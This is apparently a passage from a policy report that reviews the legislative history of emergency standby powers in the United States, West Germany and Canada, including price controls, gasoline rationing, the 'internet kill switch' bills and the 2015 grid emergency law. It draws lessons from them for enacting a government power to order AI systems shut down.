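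The same could happen with AI. A legislator might propose a shutdown power as a lighter alternative to licensing or inspections, and an anxious chamber could pass the power and the stricter rules together. Companies that see a standby power as the less burdensome option have reason to worry, as do legislators who support it only as a replacement for those rules.

Members of Congress risked little by voting for Title II in 1950 because the people it would harm had almost no allies there. Several members argued that only disloyal people would object, which made voting no risky. Austin attributes the override largely to members who ignored the bill's dangers to avoid looking soft on communism. The companies that would face AI shutdown orders have much more influence, so Title II's easy passage is weak evidence that Congress would readily approve AI shutdown powers.

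Title II went unused for 21 years, but the Justice Department did prepare six camps. *Significance of the Emergency Detention Act in Postwar Civil Liberties* puts their cost at $750,000 a year for space to hold up to 15,000 people. Congress stopped funding them after 1957. The FBI also kept an index of people it considered dangerous, which Austin says grew from 12,000 names in 1950 to 26,000 in 1954. In the late 1960s, a rumor spread among Black and radical activists that the government was about to round them up, and the law made it easy to believe.

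According to the Congressional Research Service's *Detention of U.S. Citizens*, pressure to repeal the Emergency Detention Act of 1950 came from a national campaign by the Japanese American Citizens League, which had more than 25,000 members, and from a 1968 House Committee on Un-American Activities report that suggested using the law against a new generation of militants. In September 1971 the House voted 356 to 49 for repeal, and Nixon, who had backed the Communist registration bill as a congressman, signed the repeal into law. The new law also barred the government from detaining citizens except under an act of Congress.

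The same Congress passed Title II and Title III, and no president used either one. Title III had a sunset clause and expired when Congress took no action, while Title II had none and took a four-year campaign to repeal. For a legislator who worries more about misuse than about the emergency, a sunset clause matters more than most procedural safeguards, and a sponsor gives up little by offering one.

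### Replacing a president or a legislature

Continuity-of-government laws, which keep lawful government working after its officials or buildings are lost, place fewer demands on private citizens than civil defense laws do. Like standby powers, they take effect only after a disaster, but most of them determine who will hold power without changing its extent.

The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 followed an actual vacancy in the vice presidency. Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the Constitution then offered no way to replace him as vice president. Under an 1886 law, the secretary of state was next in line. Truman thought it undemocratic for a president to choose a possible successor, and asked Congress to put the Speaker of the House first. The House agreed within weeks, but the Senate did not act at the time.

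Republicans then won control of Congress, so Truman's succession plan would now put a Republican first in line to replace him, but he asked for it again. In the summer of 1947 the Senate passed the bill by 50 to 35, with most of the opposition from Democrats, and the House passed it by 365 to 11. Hardly anyone doubted the risk, since seven presidents had already died in office. The argument was about which party would gain, and Congress passed the bill once the majority stood to gain from it. No Speaker has yet succeeded to the presidency under the 1947 act.

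The threat of nuclear war raised the harder problem of losing many officials at once. In the late 1950s, federal civil defense officials and the Council of State Governments, an association of the states, drafted model laws for state legislatures to copy. Under the main one, each senior official would name three to seven emergency successors in advance. A companion act did the same for legislators. Because many state constitutions had fixed rules on quorums and vacancies, a model constitutional amendment would let legislatures set those rules aside after an enemy attack.

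About thirty states added a continuity-of-government clause to their constitutions, most between 1958 and 1966, and others relied on ordinary statutes. No state has needed its clause. In almost every state, adding one required approval from both the legislature and the voters. The clauses cost states almost nothing and businesses nothing, and they let officials choose their own replacements. Legislators did not have to draft the text, because a respected body had supplied it and neighboring states had already adopted it. Voters who thought nuclear war unlikely, or thought no plan would help, had little reason to object.

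### The House of Representatives after 11 September

One of the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001 was probably heading for the Capitol or the White House when it crashed in Pennsylvania. Governors can usually appoint replacement senators, but the Constitution requires elections to fill vacant House seats, and special elections often take months. An attack that killed most representatives could have left the country without a working House.

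Brian Baird, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed a constitutional amendment under which members would list potential replacements in advance. If a disaster killed or disabled a majority of the House, governors would appoint people from those lists until elections could take place. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, but the House rejected it by 63 to 353 on 2 June 2004. Opponents had come close to such a disaster themselves and did not dismiss the danger, but they objected that every representative in history had won an election and wanted to keep it that way.

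In April 2004 the House passed a bill to speed up special elections, by 306 to 97, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed it again in March 2005, by 329 to 68, and Congress enacted it that summer as part of the legislative branch's funding bill. If the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies, states must now hold special elections within 49 days. State and local election offices would have to find candidates, print ballots and reach voters overseas in that time. Critics pointed out that the country might need a House during those weeks. The House dealt with part of that problem in January 2005, when it changed its rules to let a smaller group of surviving members do business.

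By the test in the opening section, these measures passed with no triggering disaster, because no attack had destroyed Congress. But even after a near miss against the legislators themselves, in a year when terrorism dominated politics, Congress passed only the easier remedy. The remedy that would have worked fastest required members to give up something they valued, and about 15 percent of those voting supported it. Sponsors of an AI bill can expect similar pressure towards a version that is easier to pass but would provide help later.

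In 2019, Washington State officials were worried about a major earthquake off the Pacific coast, and legislators proposed extending the state constitution's 1962 enemy-attack clause to "catastrophic incidents". The amendment needed two-thirds of each chamber and a majority of voters, and about 65 percent of voters approved it that November. It imposed no burden unless a disaster happened, and no organized industry opposed it. Opponents mainly feared misuse, arguing that the new phrase was too vague for a clause that lets legislators depart from constitutional rules. About a third of voters rejected the amendment, which suggests that vague triggers lose votes even when few people doubt the danger.

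### What successful laws can hide

Searches for precedents mostly turn up laws that passed, because those have names, dates and histories. Six enacted laws would be stronger evidence of feasibility if legislators had proposed seven than if they had proposed seventy, but nobody has compiled the full list of proposals. Some failures, such as Baird's amendment and the shelter program, are visible because they reached a vote or a budget. Bills that died in committee are much harder to find.

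The lopsided votes can mislead as well. Party leaders tend to schedule bills they expect to pass, usually after sponsors have removed the provisions that drew objections. The Civil Defense Act received only one opposing vote, after its drafters had given responsibility to the states and put an end date on the emergency powers. That margin reflects how well the drafters had met objections, and is weak evidence of how many members expected a nuclear attack.

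The measures that passed easily required little sacrifice from members and their allies at the time of the vote. Among the failures, shelters would have cost a great deal of money, and temporary appointments would have ended a House tradition. An AI shutdown power falls between the two groups. It would take little public money to enact, but the companies it covers would oppose parts of it, and none of these laws faced a similar opponent.

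### The missing enemy

The most serious objection to using civil defense as a model for AI is that Congress in 1950 knew which country might attack and with what weapon. Members had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union had since tested its own. Legislators who doubt the danger of AI would be acting to prevent a catastrophe that nobody has demonstrated, and the systems involved belong to American companies that many of them admire.

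An enemy also makes voting no politically riskier. The member in the previous section's example weighed the blame for opposing a power that the country turned out to need. In 1950 members risked immediate blame, even if no attack ever came, because opponents could call them disloyal. A member who votes against an AI shutdown law doesn't face that charge.

The continuity laws weaken this objection but don't remove it. Truman's succession act and Washington's earthquake amendment passed with no foreign enemy in view, so legislators can prepare for other kinds of danger. But presidents had died before, and geologists had found evidence of past earthquakes along the state's coast. As with civil defense, nearly everyone accepted that the danger was physically real, even if they thought it remote. People dispute whether the danger from AI is real.

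Sponsors could present the power as a defense against foreign states or criminals who misuse AI. Naming an enemy would probably win votes, but it would also shape the law. A power aimed at foreign attackers might not cover an American company that had lost control of its own system. Title II is also a warning about what legislators will accept when they are thinking mainly about an enemy.

Foreign rivalry can also count against a shutdown law. Few members of Congress in 1950 thought building civil defense shelters would help the Soviet Union, but a member today can argue that ordering an American AI system to stop would help China. That argument appeals most to the members who worry most about foreign threats.

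## US standby powers over prices, oil, the internet and the power grid

Few companies had reason to oppose the civil defense and continuity laws. The closest American parallels to an AI shutdown order are the standby powers Congress considered between 1970 and 2015 that would let a president give orders to private businesses. Congress approved one over prices and one over the electricity grid, debated one over oil for seven years, and abandoned one over computer networks, which critics called the "internet kill switch".

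### Price controls that Nixon did not want

In the summer of 1970, prices were rising by about 6 percent a year and midterm elections were three months away. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, and President Richard Nixon was a Republican. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for military needs, was about to expire. Wright Patman, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, added a provision to the renewal bill allowing the president to freeze prices, rents, wages and salaries. The committee approved the provision on a party-line vote.

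In the House debate of 31 July, printed in the Congressional Record (1970), Patman called the power a "shotgun in the corner" and argued that merely enacting it would discourage price increases. Ben Blackburn, a Georgia Republican, replied that the bill provided no money for enforcement, so the shotgun had no shells. H. R. Gross of Iowa complained that the president would not even have to declare an emergency. William Widnall, the committee's senior Republican, said that a small program would need about 21,000 staff to run controls that would expire in seven months.

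These objections changed few votes, since both parties wanted to renew the underlying act. The House passed the bill by 257 to 19, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment of Defense Production Act of 1950* (1970). It also rejected a motion to impose a freeze immediately, by 270 to 11. Many members were evidently willing to give the president a power they did not want to use themselves, though the two votes are not strictly comparable because the 257 were voting for the whole bill.

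The Senate had not considered price controls. Its negotiators accepted the House's text partly because the House vote had been so lopsided. Wallace Bennett, a Utah Republican, called the provision "entirely political" and noted that it would expire on 28 February 1971, soon after the elections. He said its purpose was to let Democrats blame Nixon for inflation because he had the power to stop it. The House adopted the final text by 217 to 152, according to the congressional vote database Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 336* (1970). That margin is a poor measure of opposition to price controls, because the final text also strengthened accounting rules for defense contractors.

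In *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, Nixon (1970) repeated that he did not intend to use the power. He wrote that he would have withheld approval if the Defense Production Act had not needed renewing, and that Congress should make controls mandatory if it believed in them.

Democrats in Congress gave Nixon almost unlimited discretion over prices, although Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gives less discretion to a president of the other party. Bennett offers a plausible explanation, which is that a president who holds a power also takes the blame for not using it. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 could see the same advantage in giving President Trump a shutdown power. They would still need his signature, and Nixon signed only because the power came attached to something he wanted.

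Congress then extended the power. Financial History (2021), a magazine of the Museum of American Finance, reports that Treasury Secretary John Connally told Congress in early 1971 that Nixon still had no interest in controls but would accept an extension. Organized labor also supported an extension. In *Statement by George Meany, President of the AFL-CIO* (1971), Meany told senators that the federation would accept controls if they covered all prices and incomes, including profits. It objected to singling out one industry, as Nixon had just done when he used the power to restrain construction wages.

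On 15 August 1971, exactly a year after signing the act, Nixon froze almost all prices, wages and rents for 90 days. *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act*, in the 1972 Economic Report of the President, explains that officials had prepared very little because news of their plans would have set off a rush of price increases. The Office of Emergency Preparedness ran the freeze with its 300 employees and part-time help from other agencies, including 2,500 tax officials. It received about a million inquiries and nearly 50,000 complaints, but only eight cases reached court. The power that Blackburn had compared to an unloaded shotgun worked, although officials can learn to check a price much more quickly than to judge a failing AI system.

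A meat cutters' union argued that Congress could not give the president such broad power, but a federal court upheld the act that October (Financial History). The controls outlasted the 90 days by more than two years. *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977) describes them as the first peacetime wage and price controls in American history and dates their end to 30 April 1974. Senator Edmund Muskie wanted to keep a standby version, but the Banking Committees of both chambers had already voted against it (Congressional Record).

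A skeptical legislator can conclude from this that a president's promise not to use a power is worth little, and that a short expiry date protects nobody if Congress keeps renewing the power. The original power was due to last about six months and lasted almost four years. Congress eventually let it expire, so no repeal was needed.

### Seven years of votes on oil

When Congress renewed the price-control act in April 1973, it added a power to allocate petroleum among users. The Arab oil embargo began that October, and drivers spent the winter queuing for gasoline. By the test in the opening section, most of the oil laws that followed came after a disaster. They are still useful evidence because the debate continued long after the queues ended.

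The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, sponsored by the Democratic senator Henry Jackson, gave the president "specific standby authority" over rationing (Ford Library, 1975). The Senate cleared it by 58 to 40. The act also created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stockpile of oil, and contained many other provisions that members wanted or opposed, so few voted mainly on rationing.

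Before the president could ration gasoline, the act required him to write a plan and get both chambers of Congress to approve it. During the House debate, the Republican Frank Horton proposed letting a plan stand unless one chamber rejected it. The House voted down his proposal by 231 to 155, according to Voteview.

That choice mattered in 1979. In March, President Jimmy Carter sent Congress the plan that the act required. The Senate approved it by 58 to 39 on 9 May. Carter (1979), in *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan*, stressed that it was "simply a standby measure" for a serious shortage. The House rejected it by 159 to 246 on 10 May. By then, the Iranian revolution had disrupted oil supplies and Californians were waiting in line for gasoline.

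The plan failed largely because it was specific. Members had voted for rationing in the abstract in 1975, but in 1979 they could see how much fuel their own constituents might get, and many thought the shares unfair. Sen. Bob Dole voted no because farms might not get enough, according to his office's *President's Gas Rationing Plan Gives No Assurance for Agricultural Safety, Dole Says* (1979). An AI shutdown plan could run into the same trouble if it ranked hospitals, banks and other customers by who would lose service first.

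Congress tried again that summer. On 25 July the House voted 329 to 93 against lowering the shortage needed to activate rationing from 20 percent to 15 percent. The League of Conservation Voters' *Gasoline Rationing* (1979) cites Representative Richard Ottinger's objection that the higher figure would leave the president without authority until the situation was "truly catastrophic". The Michigan Daily's *Rationing bill collapses in House* describes a Republican amendment, adopted by 232 to 187, that gave Congress two chances to block rationing, once when the president drafted a plan and again when he tried to use it. The House later adopted an amendment from the majority leader, Jim Wright, that cut this to one chance, and the bill became law that autumn.

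Under the new law, a plan would take effect unless Congress stopped it, much as Horton had wanted. Carter submitted another plan in June 1980. The House Commerce Committee voted 22 to 20 against killing it, according to Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980). The next day, opponents lost a vote to bring a resolution of disapproval to the House floor, 205 to 209 (Voteview). The same House had rejected rationing by 87 votes in 1979.

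The plans differed, and the gasoline lines of 1979 may have changed some minds. But the procedure surely helped, because supporters needed a majority in both chambers in 1979, and by 1980 that burden had shifted to opponents. A shutdown law could likewise let an order stand unless Congress voted against it. No president ever rationed gasoline under the law, and the 1979 shortage had been far smaller than 20 percent.

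President Ronald Reagan ended price controls on oil in 1981, and Congress worried about what would replace them in the next shortage. James McClure, the Republican chairman of the Senate Energy Committee, sponsored the Standby Petroleum Allocation Act. It would have required the administration to prepare rules for sharing out oil at controlled prices, and the rules would have taken effect in a shortage if Congress agreed. Independent refiners and fuel dealers supported the bill because they feared the major oil companies would cut them off when supplies ran short. The major companies opposed it.

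The Senate approved the final text by 86 to 7 on 2 March 1982, according to Voteview, and Reagan vetoed it on 20 March. Reagan (1982) told the Senate that the president already had ample emergency powers and a growing oil reserve, and that he neither wanted nor needed a general power over prices. He blamed government controls for the gasoline lines of the 1970s. He also argued that the bill would do harm even before an emergency, because companies that expected the government to share out oil would not bother to stockpile it and would have to keep supplying data to officials.

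Four days later the Senate voted 58 to 36 to override the veto, five votes short of two-thirds. Support had fallen by 28 votes in three weeks, although nothing about the bill or the oil supply had changed. Such losses are normal. Of 38 failed attempts to override vetoes from Eisenhower's presidency to Reagan's, 30 failed in a chamber that had first passed the bill by more than two-thirds, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Odds Are, Reagan Can Make His Vetoes Stick*. Members of the president's party can support a bill with little political risk until the president asks them not to. A bipartisan majority for an AI shutdown law could shrink in the same way if the president had not yet taken a position.

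Reagan's objection about stockpiling applies less to AI. An oil company could hope the government would rescue it from a shortage, but a shutdown order would cut off an AI developer's own product, so the threat of one gives the developer more reason to be careful.

### The "internet kill switch"

Early drafts of the internet power deserved the "kill switch" nickname that critics gave them. In 2009 Senators Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican, proposed a cybersecurity bill that would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). The power was so unpopular that the sponsors removed it, and the amended bill directed the president to work with industry to define a cybersecurity emergency (Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation*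 (2011)).

On 10 June 2010 Joe Lieberman, an independent who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a different bill with the committee's senior Republican, Susan Collins, and the Democrat Tom Carper. Collins argued that the country could not "afford to wait for a cyber 9/11" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Senate introduces sweeping cybersecurity bill*). The bill would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" when an attack on vital networks was under way or imminent. A new center in the Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered the owners of those networks to take protective measures. The center would have had to choose the least disruptive measures that would work, and a declaration would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed it. The president could not have used an emergency to set aside wiretapping laws, according to *New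 Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010) by EPIC, a privacy organization.

The bill did not mention switching off the internet, but it got the nickname at once. The wording gave critics some basis for this, since an order to protect a network might mean disconnecting it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, worried that the emergency powers would include authority to limit internet traffic on private systems. TechAmerica, a trade association for technology companies, warned of "the potential for absolute power". Lieberman then drew more criticism by saying on CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that "we need to have that here too". An opinion article at IVN, a site for independent voters, cited the remark in calling the bill Orwellian.

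The sponsors responded by narrowing the power. According to EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010), the committee limited the president's authority and defined more clearly which systems the bill covered. The revised bill required Congress's approval for any emergency longer than 120 days. The committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 24 June, two weeks after the controversy began, so the label did not deter the members who knew the bill best. The full Senate never voted on it. Other committees claimed jurisdiction over parts of the subject, and Senate leaders wanted to merge the competing bills before bringing one to the floor.

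The day after the committee vote, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, wrote that existing law already contained a kill switch and that the bill did not add one (Claburn (2010), in *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch*). The bill's sponsors made a similar point about the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president close or take over communications facilities during a war or threat of war. A legislator who feared presidential overreach might reasonably have preferred their bill, with its time limits and narrower orders, but that argument was harder to convey than the accusation that the bill created an internet kill switch.

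The phrase took on a much clearer meaning on 28 January 2011, when the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for five days to try to stop mass protests. In February, Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced a new version of their bill, renamed the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It stated that no federal official could shut down the internet, and it let companies challenge in court a decision that their systems were critical. By this point the sponsors were spending much of their effort denying that they sought a shutdown power, which their earlier bill had not proposed. They dropped the emergency power from the bill they introduced in February 2012.

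The 2012 bill failed even though it no longer contained the internet kill switch. Its most disputed provisions were now security standards for companies that ran critical systems, which the US Chamber of Commerce opposed as burdensome even after the sponsors made them voluntary. The Senate voted 52 to 46 for cloture on 2 August and 51 to 47 on 14 November, short of the 60 votes needed each time. The bill lost because companies disliked its everyday rules. The kill switch had been removed nine months before the second vote, although these defeats are sometimes cited as its end.

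The "kill switch" label hurt earlier proposals for emergency power over the internet. Sponsors removed or weakened the power after criticism in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and then gave it up. It is unclear whether it would have passed under a milder name, because some of the civil-liberties objections were to the text itself. Sponsors of AI legislation have since chosen the phrase themselves, in the AI Kill Switch Act.

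### Emergency orders for the electricity grid

On 9 June 2010, the day before Lieberman introduced his bill, the House passed the GRID Act by voice vote, which proposed a similar power over the electricity grid. Once the president had identified an imminent threat, the act would have let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity sales, give emergency orders to power companies. Its sponsors were Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Fred Upton, a Republican, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved it by 47 to 0.

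The GRID Act would also have let the commission impose lasting rules outside emergencies to fix weaknesses in the grid, without waiting for the industry-led body that normally drafts reliability standards. Electricity companies were willing to accept emergency orders but opposed the lasting rules. The Senate did not pass the bill, and a later attempt by Markey also failed.

In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf electricity substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. Engineers prevented a blackout by rerouting power, and the damage was about $15 million, so the attack was a near miss as defined in the opening section. It attracted little national attention until the *Wall Street Journal* described it in detail in February 2014. Members of Congress could then cite a real attack instead of relying on forecasts.

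Upton chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee by 2015, and the version that became law left out the lasting rules. The law lets the president declare a "grid security emergency" over an actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm. The energy secretary can then, without a hearing, order power companies to do whatever is necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president finds that the emergency continues.

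In return, the act largely protects companies that obey an order from penalties and lawsuits over the consequences. If a company cannot recoup its costs through ordinary prices, the commission must find another way for it to do so, usually by spreading them among customers. The act also protects sensitive information that companies share with the government.

The section became law as part of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, a five-year highway bill. Both chambers passed it on 3 December 2015, the House by 359 to 65 and the Senate by 83 to 16. President Barack Obama signed it the next day, when temporary funding authority for highways was due to run out. Also on 3 December, the House voted 249 to 174 for a broad energy bill that contained much the same grid provisions. Obama had threatened to veto that bill and it never became law, so the grid power would have failed again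 if it had stayed there.

Three weeks later, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, in the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Congress had acted before any country was known to have had such a blackout. Through 2025, no president had declared a grid security emergency.

An older power over electricity, dating from 1935, allows emergency orders to keep power plants running when supplies are short and gives the government broad freedom to decide what counts as an emergency. In 2025 the Trump administration used it repeatedly to keep aging coal plants open past their planned closing dates, over objections from Michigan and others that no real emergency existed. Officials have stretched its vague trigger to serve a wider energy policy, while the newer power, which has a specific trigger, has not been used.

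### Why the grid power passed and the internet power did not

| Power | Businesses covered | Limit on use | Bill that carried it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price controls, 1970 | Nearly all | Six months, later extended | Defense Production Act renewal | Law; in use 1971–74 |
| Gasoline rationing, 1975 | Fuel suppliers | Congress must approve a plan | Broad energy act | Law; never used |
| Petroleum allocation, 1982 | Oil companies | Congress must approve use | None | Vetoed |
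| Cyber emergency, 2010 | Critical networks in many industries | 30 days, renewable to 120 | Broad cybersecurity bill | No floor vote |
| Grid emergency, 2015 | Electricity companies | 15 days, renewable | Highway bill | Law; unused through 2025 |

The power over the grid was narrower, covering one industry and a few physical threats, so surely fewer people felt threatened by it. But Congress gave Nixon the broadest of these powers, over prices, and a bill aimed at the grid industry had failed in 2010. Narrowness may help most when a power affects speech or private communication, which powers over prices and the grid do not.

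Time limits do little to explain why Congress enacted some of these powers and not others. The failed internet bill had stricter limits than the grid law. A president would have needed Congress's consent to continue after 120 days, whereas the energy secretary can renew grid orders indefinitely with the president's agreement.

Cost recovery gave electricity companies a reason not to oppose the 2015 law. Lieberman's bill offered companies some protection from lawsuits, but most of them had no regulated prices through which to recover the cost of complying. The GRID Act of 2010 had also promised cost recovery, so this cannot fully explain why the 2015 law passed. The bigger change in the text was the removal of the lasting rules, the industry's main complaint.

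Existing regulation probably made a large difference to how the two industries saw emergency powers. Electricity companies had answered to federal regulators since the 1930s and had followed mandatory reliability standards for most of a decade. They knew the officials who would give the orders, and an emergency power added only modestly to what those officials could already do. Much of the technology industry had developed with little federal regulation and was proud of it, so an emergency power looked to those companies like the start of wider regulation.

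The explanation that fits the results best is which bill carried each power. The price and grid powers became law inside bills that Congress and the president felt they had to pass, and rationing authority was one part of a large energy act. The 1982 oil bill stood alone, and a veto killed it. But this explanation is weaker than it looks, because leaders choose what to attach. The highway bill's negotiators could add the grid section because hardly anyone objected to it, while an "internet kill switch" would probably have put the highway money at risk. Attaching a power to another bill can save it from delay or an unrelated veto, but leaders may be unwilling to attach a provision that is already notorious.

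These four cases cannot isolate a cause, because there are more plausible explanations than cases and several of them changed together. The grid power differed from the internet power in its industry, regulator, compensation, publicity and the bill that carried it. The threat also differed, since legislators could picture a blackout more easily than a cyber emergency. The most useful comparison is between the grid bills of 2010 and 2015, because the industry and its regulators stayed the same, but the Metcalf attack, the missing rules and the highway bill all came in between.

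Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, like electricity companies, but in most other respects they are closer to internet companies. They have no long-standing federal regulator and no regulated prices, so a bill's sponsor could not copy the grid law's method of recovering costs. Congress could compensate them from the federal budget instead, but members might balk at compensating a company whose own system had become dangerous. Protection from lawsuits, which the grid law also gives, would cost the Treasury nothing and be easier to defend.

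## Peacetime emergency laws in Germany, Canada and Britain

Most of the American standby powers covered a single industry or kind of attack. West Germany, Canada and Britain wrote general emergency laws, which can affect almost anyone, and opponents in all three countries worried mainly about misuse. The governments responded by giving up some of the powers they had asked for.

### West Germany, 1958 to 1968

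The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, left out any general emergency power. They remembered Article 48 of the previous constitution, which let the president rule by decree and which Hitler's government used to suspend civil liberties in 1933.

The United States, Britain and France held emergency powers in West Germany before it had its own emergency law. They kept the right to protect their troops there, even against domestic disorder, until German law gave German authorities enough power to do so, as Hillgruber (2021) explains in *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*. In 1963, West Germans learned that their domestic intelligence service had been getting the Allies to intercept mail and phone calls since 1956, including in cases unrelated to Allied security.

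Deputies who distrusted emergency powers therefore could not get rid of them by voting no. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister in 1968, said the arrangement made West Germans look like subtenants in their own house. Members of Congress face a weaker version of this choice, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without an AI statute.

Public debate over an emergency law began in West Germany in 1958, and four drafts followed. Adopting one required amending the constitution, the Basic Law. An amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The governing Christian Democrats could not reach these majorities without the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which was in opposition until late 1966. The SPD had accepted since 1960 that some emergency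 law was needed, but it set conditions.

| Draft | Who could make emergency law | Rights open to extra limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | The government, by decree | Speech, assembly, association, movement, choice of work | No party group accepted it |
| 1962 | A 30-member emergency parliament, or the government if it had to act at once | In internal unrest: speech, assembly, movement | Bundestag used it as a starting point |
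| 1965 | Mainly the emergency parliament | Fewer than in 1962 | Short of two-thirds |
| 1967 | The emergency parliament only | In internal unrest: movement | Law in 1968, after more changes |

Interior Minister Gerhard Schröder, who wrote the 1960 draft, called an emergency "the hour of the executive". Deputies of every party objected that his draft pushed parliament aside. Later drafts provided for an emergency parliament, a small committee from both chambers that would legislate if the Bundestag could not meet. By 1965 the Bundestag's legal committee had spent more than 150 hours on the text and the parties agreed on most of it, but an election was close and the SPD withheld its votes. The SPD's substantive objections had shrunk a great deal by then, so the election was probably the main reason for the delay.

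Opposition outside parliament grew as the drafts got milder. The German Trade Union Confederation feared that a government would use an emergency to break strikes. Intellectuals, students and the metalworkers' union joined a campaign called "Emergency of Democracy", whose more radical supporters compared the drafts to the 1933 law that gave Hitler dictatorial power. The lawyer Jürgen Seifert, a leading critic in the campaign, called the drafts enabling acts with a time fuse, because they granted power without saying when anyone would use it. The same objection applies to any standby power, even a carefully limited one.

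The government made matters worse by preparing in secret. The Interior Ministry expected parliament to grant it decree powers and had written emergency decrees in advance, which East Germany published in May 1966. The government admitted that the decrees existed but would not release them all. Britain's experience with the Coronavirus Act suggests that drafting orders before a crisis is sensible, but officials who draft AI shutdown orders would be wise to publish the drafts themselves.

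In December 1966 the Christian Democrats and the SPD formed a Grand Coalition, which held about nine-tenths of the Bundestag's seats. The SPD's leaders had to defend the government's emergency bill, but 96 of the party's deputies, almost half its parliamentary group, promoted their own version (Oberreuter 2018, *Notstandsverfassung 1968*). Seifert and other outside critics helped write that version. In late 1967 two committees heard 42 supporters and opponents over 45 hours of public hearings, which radio and television broadcast in full.

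The dissidents won several changes in early 1968. The SPD group backed their demands to protect union activity and limit compulsory labor. It also backed adding to the Basic Law a right for all Germans to resist anyone who tried to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy was possible. The final law also exempted ordinary labor disputes from emergency measures and required two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag to declare that the country was under attack.

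One of these concessions, the two-thirds vote, could slow the response to an attack. Another, the right of resistance, caused no delay and reassured people who remembered 1933, but it made some Christian Democrats nervous. One of them, Schlee, announced before the final vote that he and several colleagues accepted it only on the understanding that nobody could use it to resist laws made by elected parliaments.

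On 11 May 1968 about 50,000 people marched on Bonn against the planned emergency law. The union confederation held its own rally in Dortmund the same day, but soon afterwards rejected calls for a general strike because it considered striking against a Bundestag decision undemocratic. On 27 May the Allies declared that their reserved rights would lapse when the law took effect. The Bundestag passed it on 30 May by 384 votes to 100, with one abstention and 331 votes needed, according to the record of the sitting, Deutscher Bundestag's *178. Sitzung* (1968). According to Klett's school worksheet *Große Koalition*, 53 Social Democrats voted against it.

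The coalition had about 446 voting members, so it could almost certainly have passed the law without the 96 dissidents. The SPD's leaders still had reason to bargain, because they could not easily pass a constitutional change against half their own deputies and the unions that supported the party. Humanistische Union, in *Die Große Koalition setzt die Notstandsverfassung durch*, complained that the coalition settled matters privately and imposed strict party discipline. The 53 votes against suggest the discipline had limits, and Franz Neumann, an SPD deputy who opposed the law, thanked his party for leaving the decision to each member's conscience.

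People still disagree about who deserves credit for the safeguards. Ulrich K. Preuß, a legal scholar who had joined the student protests, later called the result relatively harmless and said public resistance had helped make it so. Hillgruber credits the SPD and the two-thirds rule, and regards the protest movement as purely destructive. Oberreuter is also scathing about the protesters, but by his own account their leading critics of the laws helped write the dissidents' proposals. The SPD's votes gave it the power to demand changes, and some of the ideas clearly came from outside.

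The bargaining also made the rules more complicated. The liberal deputy Heinz Starke voted no because he thought they had become so complicated that they would blur responsibility in a crisis. He wanted a government with broad powers and a parliament free to cancel any measure. His prediction is untested because no government has used the law and the emergency parliament has never met.

The law passed with no triggering disaster, by the test in the opening section. Two people died in Munich in riots over Easter 1968, after a gunman shot the student leader Rudi Dutschke, but the government's final draft was already a year old. The law passed ten years after the first debates, and most West Germans seem to have wanted some kind of law during that time. In a November 1967 poll that the interior minister cited, 69 percent said emergency precautions were necessary and 11 percent disagreed. In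 an earlier survey, 63 percent of union members thought an emergency law important, so the union leaders who fought hardest against one did not represent the views of most of their members.

### Canada replaces a power it regretted

Canada already had a standby power, and its politicians wanted a narrower one. Parliament passed the War Measures Act in August 1914, "in some panic" according to the senator who introduced its replacement (Parliament of Canada's *Emergencies Bill*, 1988). The act let the cabinet proclaim a war, invasion or insurrection, "real or apprehended", and its proclamation was conclusive proof that one existed (Niemczak and Rosen, *Emergencies Act*, 2001). The cabinet could then make almost any order it thought necessary.

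Canadian governments used the War Measures Act in both world wars, and in the second they interned Japanese Canadians and took their property. Pierre Trudeau's government used it in peacetime in October 1970, after a violent Quebec separatist group kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police arrested more than 450 people and later released 439 of them without charge. Bud Bradley gave these figures while speaking for the government in the debate printed in Parliament of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988). He also said that every party had favored a new law since 1970.

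It still took nearly 18 years. Everyone agreed on the goal and no powerful group opposed it, but no deadline forced action. The campaign by Japanese Canadians for an apology and compensation, which succeeded in 1988, probably helped to revive the issue. The delay suggests that sponsors of an AI law could persuade the doubters and still not get a bill onto the agenda.

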